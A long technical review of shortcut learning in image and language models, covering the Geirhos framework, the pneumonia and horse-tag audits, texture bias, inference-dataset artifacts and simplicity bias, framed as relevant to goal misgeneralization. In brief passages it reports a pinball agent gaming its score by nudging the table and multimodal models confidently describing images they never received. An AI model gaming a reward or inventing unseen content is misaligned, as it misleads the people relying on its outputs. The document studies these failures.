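# Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks and Its Bearing on Goal Misgeneralization

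## What counts as a shortcut: the framework of Geirhos and colleagues

Shortcut learning is the tendency of neural networks to learn decision rules that score well on ordinary tests but fail when conditions change. In the stock example, a network that has seen cows mostly on pasture can come to rely on the grass and miss a cow on a beach. The example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018) by Beery, Van Horn and Perona, who gave three photographs to a commercial image tagger. The tagger labeled a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but not "cow", and for another seaside picture the closest label was "mammal". This matters for systems that act on goals because a wrong goal, like a wrong rule, can produce perfect scores throughout training and become apparent only later.

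Three photographs are only anecdotal evidence, but Beery and colleagues measured how well animal classifiers did on pictures from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when something moves. A classifier misclassified about 19% of new pictures from the locations it had trained on and 41% of pictures from locations it had never seen. When they cropped the pictures to the animal, the error rates fell to about 8% and 20%, so the rate still more than doubled at new locations. The background therefore probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since a new location also brings different light and often a different camera.

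*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) puts failures of this sort into a common framework. It appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as a Perspective, a format for arguing how to interpret existing results. It draws on findings from computer vision, language processing, reinforcement learning and fairness research, with an acknowledged emphasis on vision, and adds one toy experiment. The article is therefore a source of definitions and hypotheses, while the evidence that full-sized networks behave this way comes from the studies it cites and from later work.

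### Four nested sets of rules

Designers train a neural network to recognise cows instead of writing out the procedure by hand. They collect examples labelled with the right answers, called the training data, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match those answers. The result is a decision rule, which maps every possible input to an output, including inputs not in the training data.

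Designers usually check the rule by testing the network on a random share of the examples, set aside before training. These test examples come from the same source as the training data, by the same procedure, so statisticians call the two sets independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), and the check is an i.i.d. test. An out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test uses examples that differ systematically from the training data, such as cows on beaches or X-rays from a different hospital.

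Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules by which of these tests they pass. They illustrate this with 4,000 training images, half showing a single white star and half a single white moon. The stars are always in the top right or bottom left quarter of the image, and the moons are always in the top left or bottom right.

The largest set contains every possible rule, and most of these are useless. One of them labels an image "star" whenever it contains a white pixel, which every image does. Within this set is a smaller set of rules that fit the training data. Some of these overfit. A table that stored the answer to each of the 4,000 images, for example, would make no mistakes on them but would be useless on a new image. A still smaller set contains the rules that also pass an i.i.d. test, including at least three different ones. A network could classify by shape, by location, or by the number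 of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. The innermost set is the intended solution, here the rule that uses shape, which still works when the object moves or changes size. A shortcut is a rule that passes the i.i.d. test but fails an o.o.d. test that the intended solution passes.

Nothing in the training images favours shape over location. Either rule correctly labels a star in the top right corner, and more images of the same kind would only repeat the coincidence of shape and location. An i.i.d. test cannot distinguish the rules either, because the coincidence holds there too.

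Geirhos and colleagues trained a fully connected network, in which every unit of the first layer has a separate connection to every pixel, and it reached 100% accuracy on the training images. On 2,000 images in which the shapes could lie anywhere, its accuracy dropped to 51.0%, about what guessing would give. Such a network could use location because it has a separate weight for each pixel, so it can add up the brightness in the two "star" quarters and subtract the brightness in the other two. A convolutional network, which slides the same small filters over the whole image, scored 100% on both sets. Geirhos and colleagues explain in a footnote that a convolutional network could not take the location shortcut "by design".

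That footnote goes too far, because convolutional networks can and do use absolute location, as Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) showed in the same year in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*. The networks get this information from the image border. When a filter extends past the edge, the software fills the gap, usually with zeros, and the network can learn filters that respond differently there. Stacked layers spread the effect far into the image. In one experiment, networks had to tell whether a red block was to the left or the right of a green one, and the experimenters put one class near the top of the image and the other near the bottom. An ordinary zero-padded network scored 99.8% on test images with the same placement and 8.4% on images with the placement swapped. A variant in which every part of each filter passes over every pixel scored 89.7% on both. Elsewhere in their article, Geirhos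 and colleagues write only that convolutions make location harder to use, which is more accurate.

Swapping the positions of the stars and moons is also a better test than scattering them at random. When they are scattered, a network that always follows location scores about 50%, and so does one that is guessing. Geirhos and colleagues show the network's answers for a few sample images, but their accuracy figure cannot distinguish the two cases. A score of 8.4% after swapping shows that the network is still applying a wrong rule, because guessing would again give about 50%.

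### Where shortcuts come from, and where they lead

Geirhos and colleagues name two sources of shortcuts. One is the data, which can contain correlations that a network can exploit. Cows usually stand on grass, so grass predicts cows, and a larger collection of ordinary photographs will contain the same link. A network that relies on this link may miss a cow that isn't on grass. Networks can also report animals that aren't there, as when a captioning network described an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

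In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann and colleagues (2024) draw a distinction that the 2020 article lacks. Some misleading correlations exist in the world, like the one between cows and grass. Others exist only in the sample. If one photographer signs all the waterbird pictures in a dataset and nobody signs the landbird pictures, the signature predicts the label only in that dataset. Better sampling removes the signature correlation, but the correlation between cows and grass remains unless someone deliberately photographs cows in other places, such as beaches.

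The other source is a kind of training that accepts any sufficient feature. A classifier only has to tell categories apart, so it doesn't need to learn everything that makes an animal a cow. Once it has a feature that separates the categories in the training data, it has little incentive to learn others. It can identify animals in photographs by the texture of their skin instead of their outline, and researchers have built cases in which the classification depends on a single pixel. Geirhos and colleagues compare this to blocking in animal learning, in which an animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food sometimes fails to learn that a second, equally reliable signal predicts it too.

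Geirhos and colleagues insist that a network that has learned a shortcut can still generalise beyond its training data. Standard image networks, for example, will label certain abstract patterns of curves "guitar" with high certainty, though they have never encountered anything like them. The networks generalise to these inputs, but not as their designers intended, which the paper calls "a failure to generalise in the intended direction". This is the framework's most useful claim for goal misgeneralization, because there would be no reason to attribute a goal to a system that merely broke down in new conditions.

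The guitar example is weaker evidence than the swapped red and green blocks. A standard classifier has to choose one of its labels for any picture, so a confident answer to a strange pattern may or may not reflect a coherent rule about curves and strings. In the blocks example, the wrong answers match a rule that the experimenters had named in advance.

### Clever Hans, the rats and Morgan's Canon

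Psychologists encountered this problem long before neural networks. Clever Hans, a German horse, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to small changes in the questioner's posture and face as the taps approached the right number. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when blinkers blocked his view. The blinkers served as an o.o.d. test because they removed the cue without changing the arithmetic.

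Geirhos and colleagues also tell a story about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in the colour of its walls, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour. The story should count only as an illustration, because its source is a conversation from the early 1990s between one of the authors and the researcher Nicholas Rawlins, who confirmed it by email in 2019.

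Under Morgan's Canon, named after Lloyd Morgan, comparative psychologists should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one will do. Geirhos and colleagues propose a "Morgan's Canon for machine learning", under which researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability when shortcut learning would adequately explain its performance. The canon puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a network has such an ability. It is not evidence that any particular network uses a shortcut, and assuming one without testing is the opposite mistake. The canon also applies to goals. Before crediting a misbehaving agent with a goal of its own, researchers should ask whether a simpler rule would produce the same behaviour.

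The preprint closes with four recommendations:

1. Treat shortcut learning as a common cause behind failures that separate fields study under separate names.
2. Interpret results carefully, since a network may have found an easy way through a dataset that looks hard.
3. Make o.o.d. tests the rule and not the exception.
4. Find out what makes a solution easy for a network to learn.

In the journal version, Geirhos and colleagues call out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) testing their most important recommendation. They also add a fifth recommendation, to ask whether anyone should solve the task at all, because shortcuts can make a harmful task look perfectly solvable.

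Geirhos and colleagues say a good out-of-distribution (o.o.d.) test should differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined intended solution, and be difficult for most current models. The last condition makes sense for people who want to improve models, but it makes failure rates on such tests weak evidence of how common shortcuts are, because the tests are chosen partly for those failures. Geirhos and colleagues also assert that networks "always learn the easiest possible solution", but their experiment doesn't test this. Unless someone measures ease separately, before training, "easiest" just means whatever the network learned.

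### Whose intention, and which test

Geirhos and colleagues concede that the choice of intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". Steinmann and colleagues build this into a formal definition, in which a task comes with a set of features that count as relevant to solving it in the intended way. Any correlation between another feature and the answer is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. Their example is a classifier meant to tell landbirds from waterbirds by looking at the bird. If its designers had wanted it to judge by habitat instead, then with the same data, the water in the background would be relevant and the bird's features would be spurious.

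Whether a network follows location or shape is a fact that an experiment can establish. The designer's purpose matters only for judging that location is the *wrong* thing to follow, but designers are often vague about that purpose. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers and found four standards for calling a correlation bad. The most common, in 44% of the papers, was that it fails to generalise, and 36% appealed to relevance to the task. Others objected that the correlation does harm or that a human would not use it. Only 12 papers relied on the statistician's definition, a correlation without causation. Bell and Wang also note that researchers who appeal to generalisation rarely state which conditions a rule must generalise to. No rule generalises to all conditions, so requiring that would make every correlation spurious.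 In the journal version of Geirhos and colleagues' paper, the intended solution is the one that does well on "all relevant o.o.d. test sets", and which test sets are relevant depends on the designer's purpose.

The stars and moons example shows how much a conclusion about what a network has learned depends on the choice of test. The convolutional network scored 100% when the shapes could appear anywhere, which shows that it did not depend on location. But the test varied only position, so a rule that counts white pixels would also have passed. This network could easily have learned such a rule, because it averages each filter's responses over the whole image before classifying it. A test with shapes of varying size would have shown whether the network relied on shape or pixel count. Geirhos and colleagues mention such a test as a possibility but report no result from it.

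A more recent definition makes this dependence explicit. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, note that the field still has no agreed formal definition, and they propose one that compares two features at a time. Applied to the stars and moons, it works as follows. Take pairs of images that agree in shape but differ in location, one object in a "star" quarter and one in a "moon" quarter. For each pair, write 1 if the network gives both images the same answer and 0 if not, then subtract 1 if the true labels are the same and 0 if not. The average is S(location). Do the same for pairs that agree in location but differ in shape, and call that average S(shape). Location is a shortcut relative to shape if S(location) is the smaller number, and the size of the bias is

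(S(shape) − S(location)) / 2.

A network that classifies purely by location gives different answers to two stars in different kinds of quarter, so S(location) is 0 − 1 = −1. It gives the same answer to a star and a moon in the same kind of quarter, so S(shape) is 1 − 0 = 1. Its bias is 1, the maximum. For a network that classifies by shape, both averages and the bias are 0.

The calculation needs pairs in which location and shape disagree. The original training set has none, so someone has to think of location as a possible problem and then supply them. The definition is also very broad. Li and colleagues prove that if a task has a feature that always gives the right answer, any model that is right on some inputs and wrong on others has a shortcut relative to that feature. By that standard, almost every error involves a shortcut, so the term no longer distinguishes the cases where a network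 follows an identifiable wrong rule.

Whether a test is out of distribution also depends on the training data, which have changed a great deal since 2020. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2020 paper, studied CLIP, a model that learns from images and captions gathered from the web. Researchers had long used sketches and paintings as an o.o.d. test for networks trained on photographs, and CLIP did unusually well on them. But at least 7.9% of a web collection of roughly 200 million images were drawings, paintings or similar pictures. When the group trained CLIP on 57 million natural images, with such pictures filtered out, it did noticeably worse on them. Much of the apparent o.o.d. generalisation came from training on the same kinds of picture, so anyone who reports an o.o.d. result for a model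 of this kind has to check its training data first.

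## Shortcuts found in image and language models: audits and controlled tests

Researchers look for shortcuts in trained models in two ways. In an audit, they use realistic data to try to find out what a model relies on. In a controlled test, they pick a cue in advance and make inputs where the cue is missing or points to the wrong answer.

### Pneumonia and the hospital behind the X-ray

One of the best-known audits concerns networks that detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a patient-care network in Indiana. In the Mount Sinai set, 34.2% of images were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% in the NIH set and 1.0% in the Indiana set.

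The main measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

That drop is easy to misread. The same network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai test images alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone, so it did no worse in Indiana than inside either of its own hospitals. The mixed test set was easier because the hospital gives so much away. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scores 0.861 on it. Nor did pooling the two hospitals visibly hurt the network elsewhere, since networks trained on NIH or Mount Sinai alone scored 0.725 and 0.756 in Indiana. Pooling did make the i.i.d.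 score a bad guide to performance at a new hospital. (Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so all the Indiana figures are uncertain.)

A network can use the hospital to predict pneumonia only if it can tell which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to do this, and it correctly identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. They then drew new sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, keeping the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and varying only how the cases were split. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, a pneumonia network scored 0.739 on patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The gain at the two hospitals is strong evidence that the network used the hospital to predict the disease. The loss in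 Indiana is less certain, because the confidence intervals for the two Indiana scores overlap.

The study doesn't establish the popular claim that the pneumonia network relied on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray. The token was highlighted in heatmaps of the separate network that identified the hospital, and even that network didn't need it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Nobody erased the token and retested the pneumonia network. Differences in scanners, image processing or compression could have revealed the hospital just as well.

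### Heatmaps and the horse classifier

A heatmap marks the parts of an image that contributed to a model's output. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, made theirs by layer-wise relevance propagation. The method starts from the model's score for a category, such as "horse", and passes that score back through the model one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

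R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of unit j, and z_ij is the contribution to it from unit i in the layer below. At the end, every pixel has a relevance, and these relevances add up to the original score.

The group compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both had excellent test accuracy on categories such as horses. The neural network's heatmaps pointed to the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps pointed to the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a tag naming their source. People often mistakenly cite the Fisher vector classifier as an example of a neural network.

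Reading thousands of heatmaps by eye is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues shrank them to a common size and had an algorithm group similar ones. The algorithm found four groups for the Fisher vector model's horse pictures: one centred on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the source tag, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. The same procedure found a shortcut in the neural network that manual inspection had missed. The network needed square inputs, so the software padded the edges of each picture. The padding around aeroplanes was usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane.

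A heatmap can suggest a shortcut but not confirm it. It shows how much each pixel contributed to one output, but it doesn't predict what the model would do if the marked pixels changed. It also doesn't show which property of the marked area the model uses. A bright patch on a horse's flank could mean that the model uses the outline or the coat. The researchers settled the horse case by editing images. When they cut out the tag, the Fisher vector model's "horse" score fell sharply, while the neural network's barely moved. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's prediction changed from "car" to "horse". For the aeroplanes, changing the padding strongly affected the neural network's output.

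The paper also describes a neural network that learned to play a pinball video game without using the flippers. It nudged the table so that the ball kept rolling over a scoring switch. Although this resembles the horse case, the fault here was the game's lenient rule against tilting the table. Training rewarded points and the network got points, so it learned the objective it was given. This is not goal misgeneralization, which requires a correct training signal.

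### Texture against shape

An influential controlled test measured whether image networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, used an algorithm to make "cue-conflict" images, which combine the contours of one photograph with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 of these images across 16 categories, using only source pictures that all four tested networks had classified correctly.

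People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, 17.2% for VGG-16, and 42.9% for the older AlexNet. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither cue, and many of the images were hard for both people and networks. Architecture alone doesn't determine the preference, since a ResNet-50 trained on pictures with randomised textures chose shape 81% of the time.

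Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to this design:

1. The "texture" also carried colour and pieces of local shape. A chair texture, for instance, can contain recognisable parts of chairs.
2. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the image than the shape did. This favours texture in networks that add up evidence from the whole picture.
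3. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

They also distinguish preferring a cue from relying on it. A network may follow texture when texture and shape disagree, yet still perform well without texture. To measure reliance, they took 800 ordinary photographs and weakened one cue at a time. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6-by-6 grid disrupted local shape too. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names. The table shows the share of original accuracy that the networks and people each kept.

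| | Less texture | No colour | Shuffled 3 by 3 | Shuffled 6 by 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 99.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 79.5% | 92.4% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.8% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| CLIP | 94.9% | 98.4% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the standard network depends mainly on local shape. However, the comparison between 80% and 28% is less direct than it looks, because shape was suppressed more severely than texture. By their own measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. They acknowledge that no filter removes a cue completely, and that shuffling adds artificial edges, which could cause errors unrelated to the loss of shape. Some modern training methods also cut or mask parts of images, so the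 better-trained networks may have been trained on images similar to those in the test.

The shuffled pictures are still a problem for the texture account, because they keep the fine surface detail and a network that needed only texture should have handled them much better. Both experiments are consistent with a network that recognises objects by small local patterns, in which surface and contour are hard to separate, and relies less than people do on how the parts fit together. A picture of a cat with elephant skin has no correct label, so the cue-conflict rates measure the network's preference between cues rather than its error rate.

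### Sentence pairs that give away the answer

The classic cases in language research come from natural language inference. A model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open. To build the large datasets SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers showed paid workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each of these three relations.

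The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MultiNLI often added "not" or "nobody" to contradict a premise, and a purpose or reason to write something merely possible. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI correctly, while always giving the most common label would score about 35%.

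This proves that the cue is in the data, but not that a model given both sentences uses it. To test that, the group split the test sets into items the hypothesis-only classifier got right (easy) and items it got wrong (hard). The best of three models given both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The gap suggests that the models relied on the cues, but 72.7% is far above chance, so they had also learned much more than the cues.

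McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested whether models rely on the wrong rule that a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of its words. The rule usually works in MultiNLI, where they counted 2,158 training examples that fit it and 261 that break it. So they wrote a test set, HANS, in which it fails half of the time. In one example, the premise "The actor was paid by the judge" contains every word of the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" but doesn't entail it.

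BERT, then a leading language model, scored 84% on MultiNLI. HANS covers the word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it, which apply when the hypothesis copies an unbroken stretch or a complete clause of the premise. BERT scored 95%, 99% and 98% on examples where the three rules gave the right answer, but 16%, 4% and 16% where they gave the wrong one. Guessing would have scored 50%, and scores this far below chance suggest that BERT was consistently applying a wrong rule, as with the swapped red and green blocks, rather than getting confused. People also found the sentences harder than usual, but paid workers did about equally well on both halves, scoring 75% and 77%.

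These models are now obsolete, but newer ones still benefit from the same cues. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) removed all the nouns from test items and measured the share of above-chance accuracy that each of eight large language models kept. On MultiNLI, the seven that answered directly kept 36% to 70%. On ANLI, whose hypotheses people wrote to fool strong models, they kept only 14% to 29%. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, kept similar shares on both (43% and 38%), but it was tested on only 400 items from each.

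The models might have been trained on MultiNLI, so the researchers tested them on 368 new items built from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Some items imitated the MultiNLI style and others avoided its best-known cues. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MultiNLI-style items than on the others. That advantage reversed when grammatical words, including the negations, were removed instead. This is good evidence that the models use the cues when words are missing, but it doesn't show that they need the cues when the sentences are intact.

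A subtler cue is the grammatical pattern of a question. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the open OLMo-2 models on facts from several subject areas, each with its own sentence pattern. The largest model completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual pattern, but only 40% in another area's pattern. Replacing key words with their opposites lowered the 94% score only to 93%.

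With random words in the right grammatical slots, the three models completed only 13% to 24% of the facts, so the paper's example of a model answering "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is not typical. Training had also deliberately linked grammatical patterns to subject areas, so the result shows only that a model can learn such a shortcut. Evidence from released models is less consistent. On one inference dataset, using a pattern from another subject area lowered OLMo-2-7B's score from 61% to 46%, but Llama-4-Maverick's only from 84% to 81%.

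### Image questions without the image

A similar test for current models that accept both text and pictures is to ask a question about a picture but leave the picture out. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models of late 2025, this way on six widely used benchmarks. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the pictures. They often described the missing picture in detail, without any sign of doubt, and reasoned from that description.

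The 70–80% includes lucky guesses, which matter a lot in multiple-choice tests. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions that had four options each in this study, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with the pictures and about 48% without. It kept 63% of its accuracy without the pictures, but only about 45% of its accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing. The 48% is still striking because MMMU-Pro already excluded questions that text-only models could answer.

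Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it outscored the leading multimodal models, and it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The comparison is uneven because only this model had trained on hundreds of thousands of questions from the same source. Still, the result shows that a model can get the top score on this benchmark without being able to interpret X-rays.

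A model can answer a visual question without seeing the image or video by using general knowledge, such as the usual height of a refrigerator, or by learning a quirk of the test, such as a counting task in which more than half of the answers are "2". *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by training a text-only model on part of a benchmark and testing it on the rest. On VSI-Bench, which generates questions about videos from templates, this training raised the score by 17.9 points, so the benchmark has quirks that a model can learn. On MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, it changed the score by less than a point. Yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, so it probably relied on general knowledge.

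Answering visual questions from general knowledge is a weaker case of shortcut learning. On *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, models averaged 51% without the image, about twice the chance rate. The paper attributes this to ordinary test-taking strategies, such as eliminating implausible options. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark, includes questions whose text states most of what the picture shows. Models can legitimately answer such questions without the picture, so it is a mistake to read their scores as a measure of vision.

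As with the hypothesis-only classifier, a model's success without the picture doesn't show what it does when the picture is there. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images. On the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models scored 34 to 61 percentage points lower without the image, even on the easiest form of the questions, so those models did use it. Some of the strongest evidence that models can come to rely on text instead of a picture comes from training. When Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions made from VSI-Bench's templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so nearly all of the apparent improvement in visual ability was possible without the video.

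### Finding a cue and isolating it

Audits can uncover cues that nobody thought to test, like the blue padding around aeroplanes, and they use the kind of data that models process in deployment. They seldom isolate the cause. The Indiana X-rays all came from outpatients, while most of the Mount Sinai ones came from portable scanners used on inpatients too ill to move, and pneumonia was also labelled more liberally at Mount Sinai. A lower score in Indiana could reflect any of these differences.

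A controlled test changes one thing at a time, but it may create the preference it measures. Models rarely have to choose between a cat's outline and an elephant's skin when classifying ordinary photographs, and OLMo-2 linked grammar to subject matter so strongly because the two were strongly linked in its training examples. The most convincing experiments start with a cue found in realistic data and alter only that cue. For example, researchers varied the pneumonia rate at each hospital or pasted a source tag onto an image of a Ferrari.

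## Why networks learn shortcuts, and what reduces them: theory and training experiments

Both the source tag and the horse itself predicted the label "horse" in the horse pictures. The usual explanation for why a model uses one and not the other is that it learns whatever is easiest. That explanation is circular unless someone measures ease before training.

### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, avoided this circularity by building data in which they knew how simple each feature was. Each example consisted of 50 numbers. The first was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut separated the classes. Each of the other 49 fell into one of five bands that alternated between the classes, so separating the classes by any one of these numbers took four cuts. They measured a feature's simplicity by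 this count, defined as the smallest number of linear pieces that a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows.

Each of the 50 numbers predicted the class perfectly on its own. To find out which ones a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature across examples, which broke its link with the class. Accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the simple feature. It did not change when they shuffled all the banded features together, even with 249 banded features and one simple one. The networks reached 100% accuracy once the researchers removed the simple feature, so they were able to learn the bands.

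The same thing happened with pictures. Each image had a handwritten digit above a photograph, either a zero above a car or a one above a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

In another experiment, the networks still relied on the simple feature when it gave the right answer for only 95% of examples and the banded features gave it for all of them. They scored about 95% on new examples, when they could have scored 100%. Their training accuracy was at least 98%, so they had presumably memorised most of the exceptions instead of learning the bands. A shortcut can therefore persist even when the training data contain evidence against it.

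These findings all depend on data built for the purpose. Nobody can count the cuts needed to recognise a cow by its shape, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesise that the misleading features in real data are the simple ones. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) say that researchers rely on semi-synthetic data because there is no general definition of a feature. They give a rigorous one, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

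A network may also learn more than it uses. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, repeated the stacked-picture experiment and trained a simple classifier on the network's internal features to test for information about the lower picture. When the upper digit predicted the class in 95% or 99% of the training images, the features contained nearly all of this information. Even when the upper digit predicted the class perfectly, the features contained enough to identify the lower picture if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing. Much of the information was missing only when the upper digit was a perfect predictor and the lower picture was a photograph. A network thus seems to neglect the intended feature completely only when the shortcut is perfectly correlated with the class and the intended feature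 is much more complex than the shortcut.

### A worked example, and gradient starvation

A case with two features is small enough to solve by hand. The label y is +1 or −1, and each input is the label times (1, 5). The first feature is the intended one and the second is a shortcut. Logistic regression gives the features weights w₁ and w₂, adds up the weighted features, and predicts +1 if the total is positive. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error. Here each step is

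Δ(w₁, w₂) = η · p · (1, 5), with p = 1 / (1 + exp(w₁ + 5w₂)),

where η is the step size and p is the probability that the model still gives to the wrong label.

Every training step points in the direction (1, 5), so weights that start at zero become (c, 5c) for some c > 0. The score on a training example is the label times c(1 + 25), so every answer is right. If the shortcut reverses at test, inputs become the label times (1, −5) and the score becomes the label times c(1 − 25), so every answer is wrong. The weights (1, 0) would give the right answers both before and after the reversal.

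By Shah and colleagues' measure, the two features are equally simple because each needs one cut. The model relies on the shortcut because its values are larger. If the shortcut were recorded in different units, so that the inputs were the label times (1, 0.5), the score after the shortcut reversed would be proportional to 1 − 0.25 and every answer would be right. The units determine which rule the model learns, even though they carry no information about the task. A simple boundary is therefore only one of several things that can make a feature "easy".

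The factor p explains why the intended feature never catches up. Both weights depend on the same remaining error, which the shortcut quickly reduces. When the model is 99.3% confident in the right label, its score has size 5 and w₁ is only 5/26, or about 0.19. Without the shortcut, w₁ would have to reach 5 for the same confidence.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020), by Pezeshki and colleagues, develops this mechanism into a theory. One feature starves another if making the first stronger reduces the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that a stronger feature starves a weaker one when training couples the two. The proof assumes two classes, two features and a network so wide that its output is almost linear in its weights. The researchers found a similar result in a small ordinary network trained to separate two crescents of points. When they moved the crescents just far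 enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network stopped using the vertical axis. Training for longer, changing the optimiser and applying the usual regularisation penalties made no difference.

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with one on large outputs. This limits how much a strong feature can raise the network's confidence, which leaves some error for weaker features to correct. With the crescents, it restored a curved boundary that used both axes. But it could not help in the two-feature example, because the two features always vary together, so any loss that depends only on the model's score would still push the weights along (1, 5). The paper's formalism treats such features as a single feature.

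### Underspecification

Any weights for which w₁ + 5w₂ is positive get a perfect score on the training data and on an i.i.d. test. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many such rules with equally good i.i.d. scores. Simplicity bias is a tendency for training to return the simpler of these rules.

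D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in practice by training 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets such things as the starting weights. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The researchers found no reliable correlation between the two scores, so choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would not have helped with pixelated images.

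Underspecification explains the differences between the 50 networks but not most of their drop in performance on pixelated images. All 50 did far worse on these images, losing roughly 56 points on average, and the seed accounts for only a few of those points. The rest could come from a bias that the networks share or from the detail that pixelation destroys.

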